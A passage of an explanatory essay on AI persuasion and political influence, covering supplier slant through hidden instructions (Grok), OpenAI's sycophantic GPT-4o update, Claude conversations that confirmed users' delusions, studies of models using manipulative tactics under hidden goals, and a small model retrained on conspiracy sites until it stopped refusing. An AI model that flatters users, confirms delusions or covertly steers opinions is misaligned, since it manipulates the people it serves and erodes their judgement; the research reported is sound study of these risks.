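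However, people seldom have to sacrifice much for their political views. One vote almost never decides an election, so people can come to support a policy that would hurt them without being worse off for changing their minds. AI could therefore affect elections even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about self-interest.

On policy, they want governments to invest in resilience, a society's capacity to keep working through a shock. They oppose nonproliferation, which tries to limit who can have powerful AI through licences, export controls or bans on open-weight models. They argue, for example, that a model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether it is for marketing or for phishing, where a criminal tricks people into giving away passwords. Refusing all such requests would make the model useless to honest customers, but granting them would help some criminals. They would put most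 of the defences where the attack arrives, such as in filters that scan incoming email.

They argue that nuclear nonproliferation was at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no comparable physical bottleneck, and they expect rivals to match the leading systems within months. Restrictions might also leave people dependent on a few companies' models, so that one flaw would affect everyone. They recall that the American government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations lifted the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

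Kapoor and Narayanan's alternative, resilience, is hard for governments to carry out. Legislatures must fund it and many agencies must work together, whereas a president can restrict a few companies with a single order. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the United States is bad at this slower kind of policymaking and has a poor record on resilience. They reply that it should get better at it, which is good advice but does not yet justify relying on resilience.

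The essay also leaves much of the argument about AI and minds open. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI, so they don't answer Zweibelson or NATO's Chief Scientist. They take the erosion of trust and the concentration of power seriously, and think these matter more than catastrophe if AI is a normal technology. Social media is their example of a technology that markets and regulators handled badly. People can usually trace an injury from a faulty car to the manufacturer, but it is much harder to show that a news feed made someone angry or misinformed. Influence by AI will probably be as hard to trace. A legal reviewer at Jotwell notes that the essay's argument does not extend to laws against present harms such as misinformation and deepfakes, so someone can consider AI a normal technology and still want to regulate it.

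### A technology that answers back

*AI Is Not Normal Technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor are too quick to conclude from the gradual arrival of AI's effects that AI is like earlier technologies. The argument from past scares has a similar gap, because general AI can answer people's objections, and radio broadcasts, Facebook ads and doctored photographs could not.

Mercier's own theory suggests that this difference matters. He says people ignore mass media partly because they can't exchange arguments with the sender, and that they change their minds most when somebody gives them good arguments. Unlike an advertisement, a chatbot can exchange arguments with people, so his theory would predict that it persuades better. The failures of past propaganda give little reason to expect otherwise.

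Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, accepts that most mass persuasion has failed, but argues that chatbots may not arouse the suspicion that made it fail. People look for reasons to doubt what they hear, and provisionally accept it if they find none. A person usually has to know a difficult subject to speak fluently about it, but a chatbot is equally fluent when it is wrong. It also has no visible stake in the answer, whereas listeners discount a salesman's claims because they know he wants a sale. It is endlessly patient without effort, and its users think of the exchange as help, so they may not be on guard against persuasion.

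Maynard presents this as a hypothesis and considers only assistants built to be useful, leaving deliberate manipulation aside. He also offers some grounds for hope, since people learn much of their vigilance and became sceptical of advertising during the twentieth century. They may learn to discount a chatbot's fluency too, although an advertisement is much easier to recognise than a slanted answer to a sincere question.

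Defenders of the comparison with older media accept that chatbots can persuade, but Simon and Altay argue that chatbots seem to do so mainly with facts and relevant counterarguments, which should favour the truth. In one experiment, a chatbot reduced belief in false conspiracy theories but not in real conspiracies, such as the CIA's MK Ultra programme. The same lead researcher and colleagues later reported that AI can also persuade people of conspiracy theories, which weakens Simon and Altay's argument (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*).

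Stafford argues in *Language models are persuasive* that if models fill their answers with invented facts, people will come to trust them less. This is plausible for mistakes that people discover, such as a made-up court case or a wrong polling date. The argument is weaker when every statement is true but the selection favours one side, because the user may never find out what the model left out.

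In their most interesting reply, Simon and Altay compare chatbots to spouses. A spouse answers back, knows the other person intimately and has years to make a case. Yet researchers have found little evidence that people adopt their partner's politics through argument. Couples agree mostly because people choose partners who already share their views. If decades of conversation with a spouse rarely change a person's politics, a chatbot may not do much better. The comparison works well for AI companions and for questions on which people already have firm opinions. It is weaker for a new tax proposal or an unfamiliar candidate, because people ask an assistant about these to get information, and a spouse may know no more than they do.

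Simon and Altay can't rule out that AI companies themselves will manipulate users, to please politicians or for their own political ends. They expect people would notice all but the subtlest attempts, and that a backlash would follow. That expectation is reasonable for a newspaper, whose rivals can read the same articles as its subscribers. But an AI assistant gives each user a separate answer in private, so outsiders would need to run many test conversations to find a consistent bias.

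## The view that the danger lies with whoever runs the assistants people rely on

The company that runs an AI assistant doesn't have to win an audience, because its users come to it with questions and usually want an answer they can act on. On this view, the main danger is a small slant in the answers people ask for every day. The company may intend the slant, but it can also come from a training method that nobody expected to affect anyone's opinions.

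### From reliance to influence

Suppose a student asks an assistant about the Seattle General Strike of 1919 because asking is quicker than comparing several accounts. The assistant gives her one summary, where a search engine would have given her a page of links, and she learns that version unless she asks for another. Nobody seems to be arguing for anything, so she has no reason to be on her guard. Other students who ask get summaries with much the same emphasis.

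Shu, Karell and colleagues tested almost exactly this in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (2026). They had 1,912 Americans read summaries of the strike and of the 1968 student protests that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments. Some read Wikipedia's account and others read summaries by OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers had told only to act as a historian and teacher. The AI summaries were factually accurate. Participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). Wikipedia's readers averaged 3.47, readers of the ordinary AI summaries averaged 3.57, and readers of AI summaries deliberately given a liberal framing averaged 3.67. The ordinary summaries therefore had about half the effect of the slanted ones.

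A tenth of a point on that scale is equivalent to only 2.5 points on a 100-point scale, and the experiment covered two events and one model that is now old. It also measured distance from Wikipedia, which may itself be slanted. But a fact-checker would have found nothing to correct in the AI summaries.

Help with writing can have a larger effect. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal. For some of them, the researchers had an AI suggest slanted ways to finish their sentences. People who saw the suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than people who did not, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Velez and colleagues measured about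 the same shift after an openly persuasive conversation. Yet roughly three-quarters of the people who saw the suggestions called them reasonable and balanced.

Even people who accepted none of the writing assistant's suggestions shifted toward its slanted views. The assistant also had more effect than the same suggestions shown as plain text, partly because it led people to work those views into their own writing. Warning people about the bias, before or after they used the assistant, did not reduce the shift.

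The researchers took their measurements just after the writing task. But in a longer test, Velez and colleagues had an assistant quietly argue about basic income for eight weeks, and it had little effect on political views. One likely reason for the difference is that the essay writers had to think about the exact issue on which the AI was slanted, whereas basic income often never came up in the longer test. Quiet influence may therefore matter most when people raise the disputed issue with the assistant themselves.

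Small effects could still add up if they all push in the same direction. Newspaper columnists disagree with each other, so some of their influence cancels out, but a slant in one widely used model would push many people the same way. Mor Naaman, who worked on the writing experiments, told Science News that changing 20,000 minds in Pennsylvania could be enough to swing an election.

But users do not always get the same slant. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* describes an MIT project whose researchers think it is too early for firm conclusions about systematic bias. A model that flatters users by agreeing with everyone pushes a socialist and a libertarian in opposite directions, which could divide a country but would not steer it towards the supplier's preferred policy.

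### How a supplier can tilt the answers

A supplier can tilt answers at several stages, starting with the training data. In June 2025 Elon Musk asked users of his social network X for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to train Grok, his company xAI's chatbot, on. Czopek reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025) that the replies included the false claim that second-hand smoke isn't real. Data can also tilt a model without anyone intending it. *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* argues that because models predict text based on how often it occurs, they will spread majority accounts of history far more than minority ones.

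Post-training gives the supplier finer control. The supplier chooses which qualities in an answer to reward and how much each one counts, so rewarding one side's arguments slightly more could produce a model that favors that side, with no written instruction for an outsider to find.

The quickest way for an operator to slant an assistant is to give it hidden instructions. In one experiment, 299 Democrats and Republicans were given a neutral, liberal or conservative chatbot, and the researchers made the slanted versions by adding instructions that participants could not see. A few chats were enough to change participants' political opinions, PsyPost reports in *Just a few chats with a biased AI*.

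Suppliers also decide what their models will refuse to do. Some refusals protect people, but guardrails against hateful content can stop a model from discussing historical violence against a minority. A user who is refused an argument can't see whether someone who asked for the opposite argument was refused too.

When an assistant searches the web, the sources it consults can also tilt its answers. In October 2026 Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 American races and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Grok 4.7 picked the Republican in 92% of its answers, partly on the basis of conservative sources. Without web access it declined to choose in 27 of 30 cases, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026). The researchers also found instructions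 they had not written in some Grok queries.

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat 97% of the time. OpenAI objected that the test used its developer interface and demanded a recommendation, whereas ChatGPT itself refuses to tell people how to vote. Parikh replied that simple prompts got the consumer apps to make largely the same choices, as Сизов reports in *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (2026). Few voters will demand a recommendation, but Parikh's more important concern is that the same leanings could affect answers to milder questions, such as which issues matter most in an election.

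### Grok's altered instructions

Grok is the best-documented case of a supplier changing its assistant's politics. In February 2025, users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation on X, and the reasoning it displayed included an instruction to ignore sources that said Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI engineer said that an employee had made the change without understanding the company's values, that Musk was not involved, and that xAI had reversed the change as soon as users pointed it out.

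In May, Grok brought up "white genocide" in answers about baseball. xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. The company promised tighter internal review and began publishing Grok's system prompts.

Over the July 4 weekend xAI told Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. Within days Grok was posting praise of Hitler. xAI apologised and blamed an update that had accidentally restored old instructions for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. That month the AI researcher Simon Willison found that Grok looked up Musk's posts before answering controversial questions, as Techdirt reports in *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon's Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025).

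These failures were so crude that users noticed them at once, but a New York Times test found a subtler change. Reporters put 41 political questions to Grok under the system prompts xAI had used at different times. xAI had published these prompts, which presumably made the test easier. By 11 July, the new instructions had moved more than half the answers to the right, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. In May, Grok had declined to say whether the American left or right had been more violent since 2016, but under the July instructions it blamed the left.

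xAI also sold businesses a version without these instructions, and its answers were much more neutral, so the slant came largely from xAI's editing and not from the underlying model. The editing had limits, though. Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination, which suggests that a supplier can't simply type in whatever politics it likes.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, which OpenAI had not intended.

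OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had started to reward the model for answers that users gave a thumbs-up. People sometimes prefer agreement, and OpenAI believes that this change, combined with several others, weakened the main training signal that had kept flattery in check. The company had no specific test for flattery before launch. Its automated test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users' response was positive.

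By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. The quick correction is reassuring, but it also means one company changed the tone of advice for hundreds of millions of people twice within a week. A milder version of the flattery would presumably have passed the same tests and might have stayed in place.

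### Wrong answers about elections

An assistant can also affect an election by getting facts wrong. Researchers at Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about politics, health care, foreign affairs and other news topics. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). When the researchers also counted bias and poor choice of sources, 90% of the election answers failed.

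A voter who gets the wrong deadline from an assistant could miss the vote. Voters could check such details on an official website if the assistant sent them there. States United, an American democracy organisation, found that ChatGPT and Google's AI pointed people to authoritative election information less than half the time.

Factual errors show how much can depend on a supplier's quality control. Two neighbours who ask the same question could get different answers because they use different assistants, and neither would have an obvious reason to check. Such errors are not evidence of manipulation, since a wrong date need not favour either party.

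### Attachment and weakened judgement

Many people also ask assistants about their partners, their health and their fears. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that such conversations could weaken people's judgement. The four researchers, two of them at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million conversations on Claude's consumer service from 12 to 19 December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they had AI models read the conversations. One model discarded irrelevant chats, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on several risks.

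The most common severe problem was that Claude could distort a user's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion or inventing information. This occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some, Claude answered "CONFIRMED" when users described being stalked by relatives or intelligence agencies, and treated technical glitches as proof. In others, it wrote all of a user's romantic messages and included instructions to wait three or four hours before replying. Some users later regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, saying things such as "it wasn't me".

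A rate of one in 1,300 is low, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations. The risk also varied by topic, with at least a moderate problem of some kind in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those on software.

These figures mostly measure the potential for harm. The researchers found signs that a user had actually adopted or acted on a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations. They consider this a lower bound, because people who regret following advice may never come back to say so. The automated ratings are also rough. They fell within one level of a human's rating more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. The researchers also did not compare Claude with other sources that might have confirmed the same suspicions, such as a friend or a horoscope.

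Attachment seems to make the risk worse. Among conversations with at least a moderate problem, signs of real effects were more common when the user was strongly attached to Claude or treated it as an authority. In extreme cases, users called it "Master" and asked permission for basic decisions. The researchers could not tell whether attachment made people follow bad advice or whether people in trouble were more likely both to become attached and to follow bad advice. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned people to warmer or colder chatbots and showed that warmth itself increased attachment.

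Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with at least a moderate problem. The same signal had helped push GPT-4o into flattery. A company that trains its assistant to please people could therefore weaken their judgement without meaning to.

### Why equal access leaves the supplier in charge

Hackenburg and colleagues warn that contests of persuasion could come to depend on access to the most powerful AI, but equal access would not remove the supplier's power over what the AI will argue. In a referendum on rent control, for example, both campaigns might pay the same price for the same model. If the model will argue for rent control but offers only a balanced summary when asked to argue against it, one campaign can use AI to persuade voters around the clock, while the other has to rely on people, who are less effective in text. The supplier would then influence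 the vote without endorsing a side or spending any money on it.

Wider access can increase the supplier's power over ordinary users. A free assistant for every household would reduce the gap between rich and poor users, but it would also expose more people to the company's slant. Sharma and colleagues draw a comparison with doctors, who control which drugs a patient can get and also explain the illness. Giving every patient a doctor doesn't remove that power, which is why the medical profession trains doctors in ethics and expects them to act in the patient's interest.

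Suppliers that have this power may not use it, because they have customers of every political persuasion and an openly partisan assistant would drive many of them away. OpenAI says it designs ChatGPT to be objective by default. But Musk has promoted Grok as an alternative to chatbots he considers left-leaning, so at least one owner seems to see a market for an assistant with different politics.

### Whether rivals and users would correct a slant

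Competition limits what any one company can do. In Convovo's test, Grok and OpenAI's model agreed on fewer than one race in ten, so neither company could easily pull the whole country its way. But people may choose the assistant that shares their politics, as many already do with newspapers. And if assistants compete for users' approval, the evidence from GPT-4o and Claude suggests that competition will sometimes reward flattery.

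Users can switch only if they notice a problem. Suppose an assistant favours one side in 55% of its answers on disputed questions. Someone who asks ten such questions would typically get five or six answers that favour that side, which looks like balance. An auditor would need about 400 answers to distinguish the slant clearly from chance. Outsiders including Willison, the New York Times and Convovo have done some of this auditing. Simon and Altay expected people to notice all but the subtlest manipulation, and this has held up fairly well for Grok, though xAI made manipulation easier to notice by publishing Grok's instructions.

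The most persuasive objection is that assistants often leave people better informed. In NPR's test, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots correctly debunked false stories spread by foreign governments about three-quarters of the time. One expert told NPR that a teacher would be "ecstatic" if students did as well with a search engine. Another said that search engines were never neutral either. *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters*, from Stanford Impact Labs, describes a study of 2,474 voters in California and Texas during the 2024 election. Voters given an AI guide based on Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan reference site, chose candidates closer to their own policy preferences than voters who used their usual sources.

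These are good reasons to use assistants, but not to stop worrying about who controls them. The voter guide used a database chosen for its neutrality, while a general assistant draws on whatever its supplier trains it on or lets it search. Yamil Velez, who led the eight-week experiment, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that a year earlier he would have advised voters to use a search engine, but that AI tools were becoming more accurate. He also thought these tools probably favour the more vocal candidates, which can happen even when everything an assistant repeats is true.

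## How strongly AI changes minds compared with people

Early experiments gave little evidence that AI is more persuasive per contact than people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled studies that directly compared messages from AI and from people. The average difference in persuasiveness was 0.02 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero.

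That average hid large differences between studies. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) attributes most of them to the model, the topic, and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message. The AI had also been compared with fairly weak human persuaders. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) found that a model could be more persuasive than people who stood to earn money by persuading, but these people were ordinary members of the public with no special training.

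### Matches against debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with a total of 18,978 conversations. In three of them, AI models and people tried to persuade participants to support British policy proposals in text chats. The researchers first recruited 132 ordinary adults as persuaders from Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. To give the human side a better chance, they then looked for skilled persuaders by running a three-week tournament among 1,154 other people. They invited the best back, and 87 of them took part.

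The researchers also recruited 56 debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition and four of whom were world champions. The debaters chose the proposals they expected to argue best, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The last group was 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations on doorsteps or in the street. The researchers paid them £140 an hour.

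The AI models moved participants' agreement by about 13 percentage points compared with the control group. No group of people came close:

| Persuaders | Their shift (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers also estimated each person's effect separately, in case the average hid a few unusually persuasive people. The best of the 275 people in the first two experiments, a debater, was 4 points behind the AI. These estimates are rough because each person held few conversations, with group averages of about 8 to 25. But the AI also led on all ten proposals, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Its lead was somewhat smaller among participants who already knew more about the issue.

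### Speed, length and the number of facts

The AI had the obvious advantage of writing far more. A debater's reply averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds, while the AI's averaged 294 words and took under a second. The researchers tested how much this mattered by improving the debaters and handicapping the AI.

Forty-three of the debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could chat with the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also reread their own conversations, see how far each one had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts in them, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1 point, which could easily be chance. The AI's lead over them went from 6.0 points before coaching to 4.1 after it. (The first figure is higher than the 4.6 in the table because it compares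 the debaters only with the AI in the same experiment.)

Restricting the AI reduced its lead over the debaters much more than coaching them did. When the researchers limited the AI to about 55 words per message and made it wait about 92 seconds before replying, it tied with the coached debaters. Participants exchanged as many messages with the slowed AI as with the fast one, so the fast version had not won by keeping them talking longer.

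The researchers think the explanation is that the AI writes long messages instantly and can fill them with checkable claims, such as a figure for hospital waiting times. The unrestricted AI made about 37 of these claims per conversation, and the slowed AI made about 12. Participants rated the slowed AI almost 12 points lower on a 100-point scale, both for the strength of its arguments and for how much they felt they had learned from it. Their sense of being understood fell only about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were.

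It isn't clear why messages with more claims are more persuasive. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the fact that matters to a particular reader. People may also take a long list as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing the claims themselves.

The evidence for this account is good but incomplete. Slowing the AI changed its speed, its length and its number of claims, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The coached debaters also don't fit the account neatly. Coaching added about 1.6 claims to their conversations, a 54% increase that still left them making fewer than five, yet they tied with an AI that made 12. Good debaters apparently persuade more with each fact than the AI does, and the AI makes up for this by using more facts.

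Participants were bad at noticing false claims. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether participants thought their partner had lied or made things up, and they felt just as well informed by false claims as by true ones. The open vigilance that Mercier describes can't help people much with an unfamiliar statistic about planning law.

### What makes one model more persuasive than another

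In three earlier experiments, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI's persuasive power comes mainly from model size, in which case only a few rich companies would have it. The study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, was published in *Science* in December 2025. The researchers had 19 models argue about 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. No human persuaders took part, but the large number of participants let the researchers vary the model, its training and its instructions separately.

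GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in a chat than in a 200-word written message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. This supports the argument that a technology that can reply differs from an advertisement. But *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found no clear benefit from interaction in two American studies, so the size of the advantage probably depends on how the conversation goes.

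Models trained with more computation were only moderately more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase. Post-training could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o, the same size but released seven months apart, differed by 3.5 points, more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computation. The researchers could not see what OpenAI had changed.

The researchers then tried their own method of making models more persuasive. They used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a second model to predict how much a reply would shift the reader's view. At every turn, the first model drafted at least 12 replies and the second picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. The researchers count this as post-training, although it works by selecting among a model's replies. The method raised the persuasive effect of open-weight models by 2.3 points on average.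 The small model Llama 3.1 8B rose from about 6 points to about 9, level with the older of the two GPT-4o versions. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points.

Another method, training the models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, brought no reliable gain. Imitation worked better for Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*. They started with a copy of the small Llama model that someone had already altered to refuse less, but it still refused to make texts more persuasive. It complied after they trained it on conspiracy websites. They then trained it on persuasive arguments. In a test with 835 Americans, this second round of training increased the effect of its texts by 0.30 standard deviations over the conspiracy-trained version.

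The two teams disagree about how to make a model more persuasive, perhaps because one tested conversations and the other single texts. But both succeeded with a small, freely available model, without needing a leading company's resources. A campaign or a hostile government could do the same, whatever limits the leading companies put on their own models.

Personal tailoring, which many people feared after Cambridge Analytica, made AI messages only slightly more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues gave models a participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and in some versions also trained them on details such as age, gender and party. This increased persuasion by 0.4 points on average, and no method added more than 1 point. Argyle and colleagues also found that tailored messages were not clearly better than a generic one.

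An earlier result seems to conflict with these findings. In an experiment that Dalmiere and colleagues describe, GPT-4 with personal information about its opponent had 81% higher odds of persuading them than a human without such information. But that comparison changes both the persuader and what the persuader knows, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the information. A better reason for caution is that the models in all these tests knew only a handful of facts about each person. None of the experiments tested an assistant that someone has confided in for two years, which would know far more.

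Instructions made more difference than tailoring. The most effective of eight strategies was to provide facts and evidence, which moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques that psychologists and campaigners favour did worse than the plain instruction. These included moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader encourages people to talk about their experiences and listens without judging.

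### Persuasion and accuracy

The models' claims were often wrong, and more often when the models were most persuasive. Across the Science experiments, the researchers used AI to check 466,769 claims, had professional fact-checkers verify a sample, and rated 81% as accurate. But when they told the newer GPT-4o to rely on facts, its accuracy fell to 62%, from 78% under other instructions. That version was also more persuasive than its predecessor but about 12.5 points less accurate. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 16 points on average, and people who began opposed by 26.5 points, but that nearly 30% of its claims would be false.

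This doesn't mean that falsehoods persuade better. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," said David Rand, one of the researchers, in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. A likelier explanation is that a model that keeps producing facts may eventually run out of reliable ones and start using weaker material. This explanation comes from *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by the UK AI Security Institute, which took part in the research. When the researchers told one large Llama model to make facts up, it became no more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised its share of false claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

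So a developer could probably build an honest AI persuader without making it much less persuasive. In the 2026 experiments, some AI models were more accurate than the human persuaders, though others were much less accurate. But if readers can't tell true claims from false ones, a campaign faces no consequences for using an inaccurate model unless someone outside the conversation checks its claims.

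### Voters choosing between candidates

People may change their minds easily about a policy they have hardly thought about, so their choice of president ought to be a harder test. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes experiments that Lin and colleagues published in Nature the same week as the Science paper. Before the 2024 American election, 2,306 people exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. It had instructions to be respectful and stick to facts, and participants knew it would try to persuade them.

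In experiments on the race between Trump and Harris, talking to an AI raised support for its candidate by about 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris after about six minutes of conversation. Similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland found larger effects, of about 10 points. Effects also reached double figures on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. One plausible reason is that Americans had already heard almost everything about Trump and Harris, but had much less settled views about psychedelics.

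Facts again seem to explain much of the AI's effect on voters. Science in Poland reports that the Canadian AI's effect dropped by more than half when the researchers stopped it from citing facts and data. In all three countries, AI models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for their opponents, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). A voter could therefore get less accurate information about one side even if the model's operator had told it to make only true claims.

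The American effect was about four times that of the average political advertisement in the 2016 and 2020 campaigns. This doesn't show how AI compares with people, because no human persuaders took part. It also compares a six-minute conversation with an advertisement that may last half a minute. A fairer comparison would be with a canvasser who talked to the same voters for six minutes, and the studies that tested AI against canvassers suggest that the AI would still have been more persuasive, but by a smaller margin.

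### Whether manipulative tactics help

In all these experiments, researchers either told the AI to argue with facts or found that facts worked best. It could still be more persuasive when it plays on people's fears. Akbulut and colleagues tested this with Google's Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment in invented funds or a choice between two invented food supplements. Two versions of the model had a hidden goal, one with instructions to use manipulative tactics and the other with instructions not to deceive anyone or make things up. A third group of participants read cards that favoured one side.

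On policy questions, the model instructed to manipulate used at least one manipulative tactic in 30.3% of its replies. The other version did so in 8.8%, without being told to. Both changed more minds than the cards did, but the researchers found no significant difference between the two versions.

In the other subjects, the manipulative tactics sometimes helped. The manipulative version strengthened people's existing views about investments more than the other version did, but it was no better at reversing those views or getting people to stake their own bonus. On supplements, it reversed more people's preferences. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt tended to change fewer minds, while those that disparaged outsiders tended to change more. These are correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt mainly when someone was already resisting.

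The results also varied a good deal by subject and country. The AI did best on investments and worst on health, perhaps partly because the health cards, which were made to look like reviews from a focus group, were unusually persuasive themselves. Participants in India responded differently from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. Most other figures on AI persuasion come from British or American volunteers, so there is little reason to expect them to hold in India.

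### From opinions to actions

In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether AI could also get people to give money. Each participant chatted with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from Appco UK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children in earlier years. Participants could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, more than three times the canvassers' 6.6 pence. More people donated after talking to the AI, and those who donated gave more.

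Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, accepts that AI beat the professionals here but thinks the result is overstated, because decisions about fractions of a pound may not resemble real donations. The criticism is fair, since street fundraisers often want a monthly payment from a bank account, and people who give away 40 pence they received ten minutes ago might well refuse that. But the stakes were equally low for the canvassers, so the small sums cast more doubt on the size of the AI's effect than on whether it outperformed them.

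Changing opinions and prompting action may be different skills. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people, in which AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. But the AI's effects on attitudes did not correlate with its effects on behaviour. Providing information drove the changes in attitude, but there was no evidence that it drove the actions. The charity experiment fits this pattern, since the researchers told Claude to describe what a donation would achieve, not simply to supply as many facts as possible.

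Nobody can therefore say how many votes or signatures a 13-point change in opinion would produce. AI might change many opinions that people never act on, or get people to act without changing their opinions much.

### How long the effects last

Most of the effect disappears within months. In the Science experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after one month. About a third of the effect on American voters also remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 people again after five to ten months. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

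The AI's effect faded no faster than the human one. This is mildly surprising, because people given 37 claims in a quarter of an hour have little time to think about any of them, and psychologists generally find that opinions formed without much thought are less stable. Velez and colleagues saw slower fading over a shorter period. In a side experiment, they paid people to discuss social media with an assistant instructed to present it favourably, and about 60% of the initial effect remained three weeks later.

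Corrections of false beliefs may last longer than changes of opinion. In a 2024 experiment that Linch describes, conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, and the reduction lasted at least two months. A person who learns why a theory is false has a reason to keep rejecting it, whereas someone who has moved from 40 to 53 on a housing proposal will keep hearing arguments from both sides.

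How much the fading matters depends on what the persuader wants. A campaign that reaches voters in the last week needs the effect to last only a few days, and a fraudster needs it to last until the money arrives. Changing what a country believes would take repeated conversations, and it is not yet known whether repetition would maintain the effect or strengthen it.

### How far the greater strength extends

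There is now good evidence that AI is more persuasive per contact than a skilled person in text conversations between strangers. A campaign that replaced its canvassers with AI in such conversations could expect to nearly double the immediate effect of each one, if voters responded as the participants did. That gain is real, but calling AI a weapon against minds overstates it. The AI persuaded people as a well-prepared debater would, by giving reasons and figures, but it did so faster.

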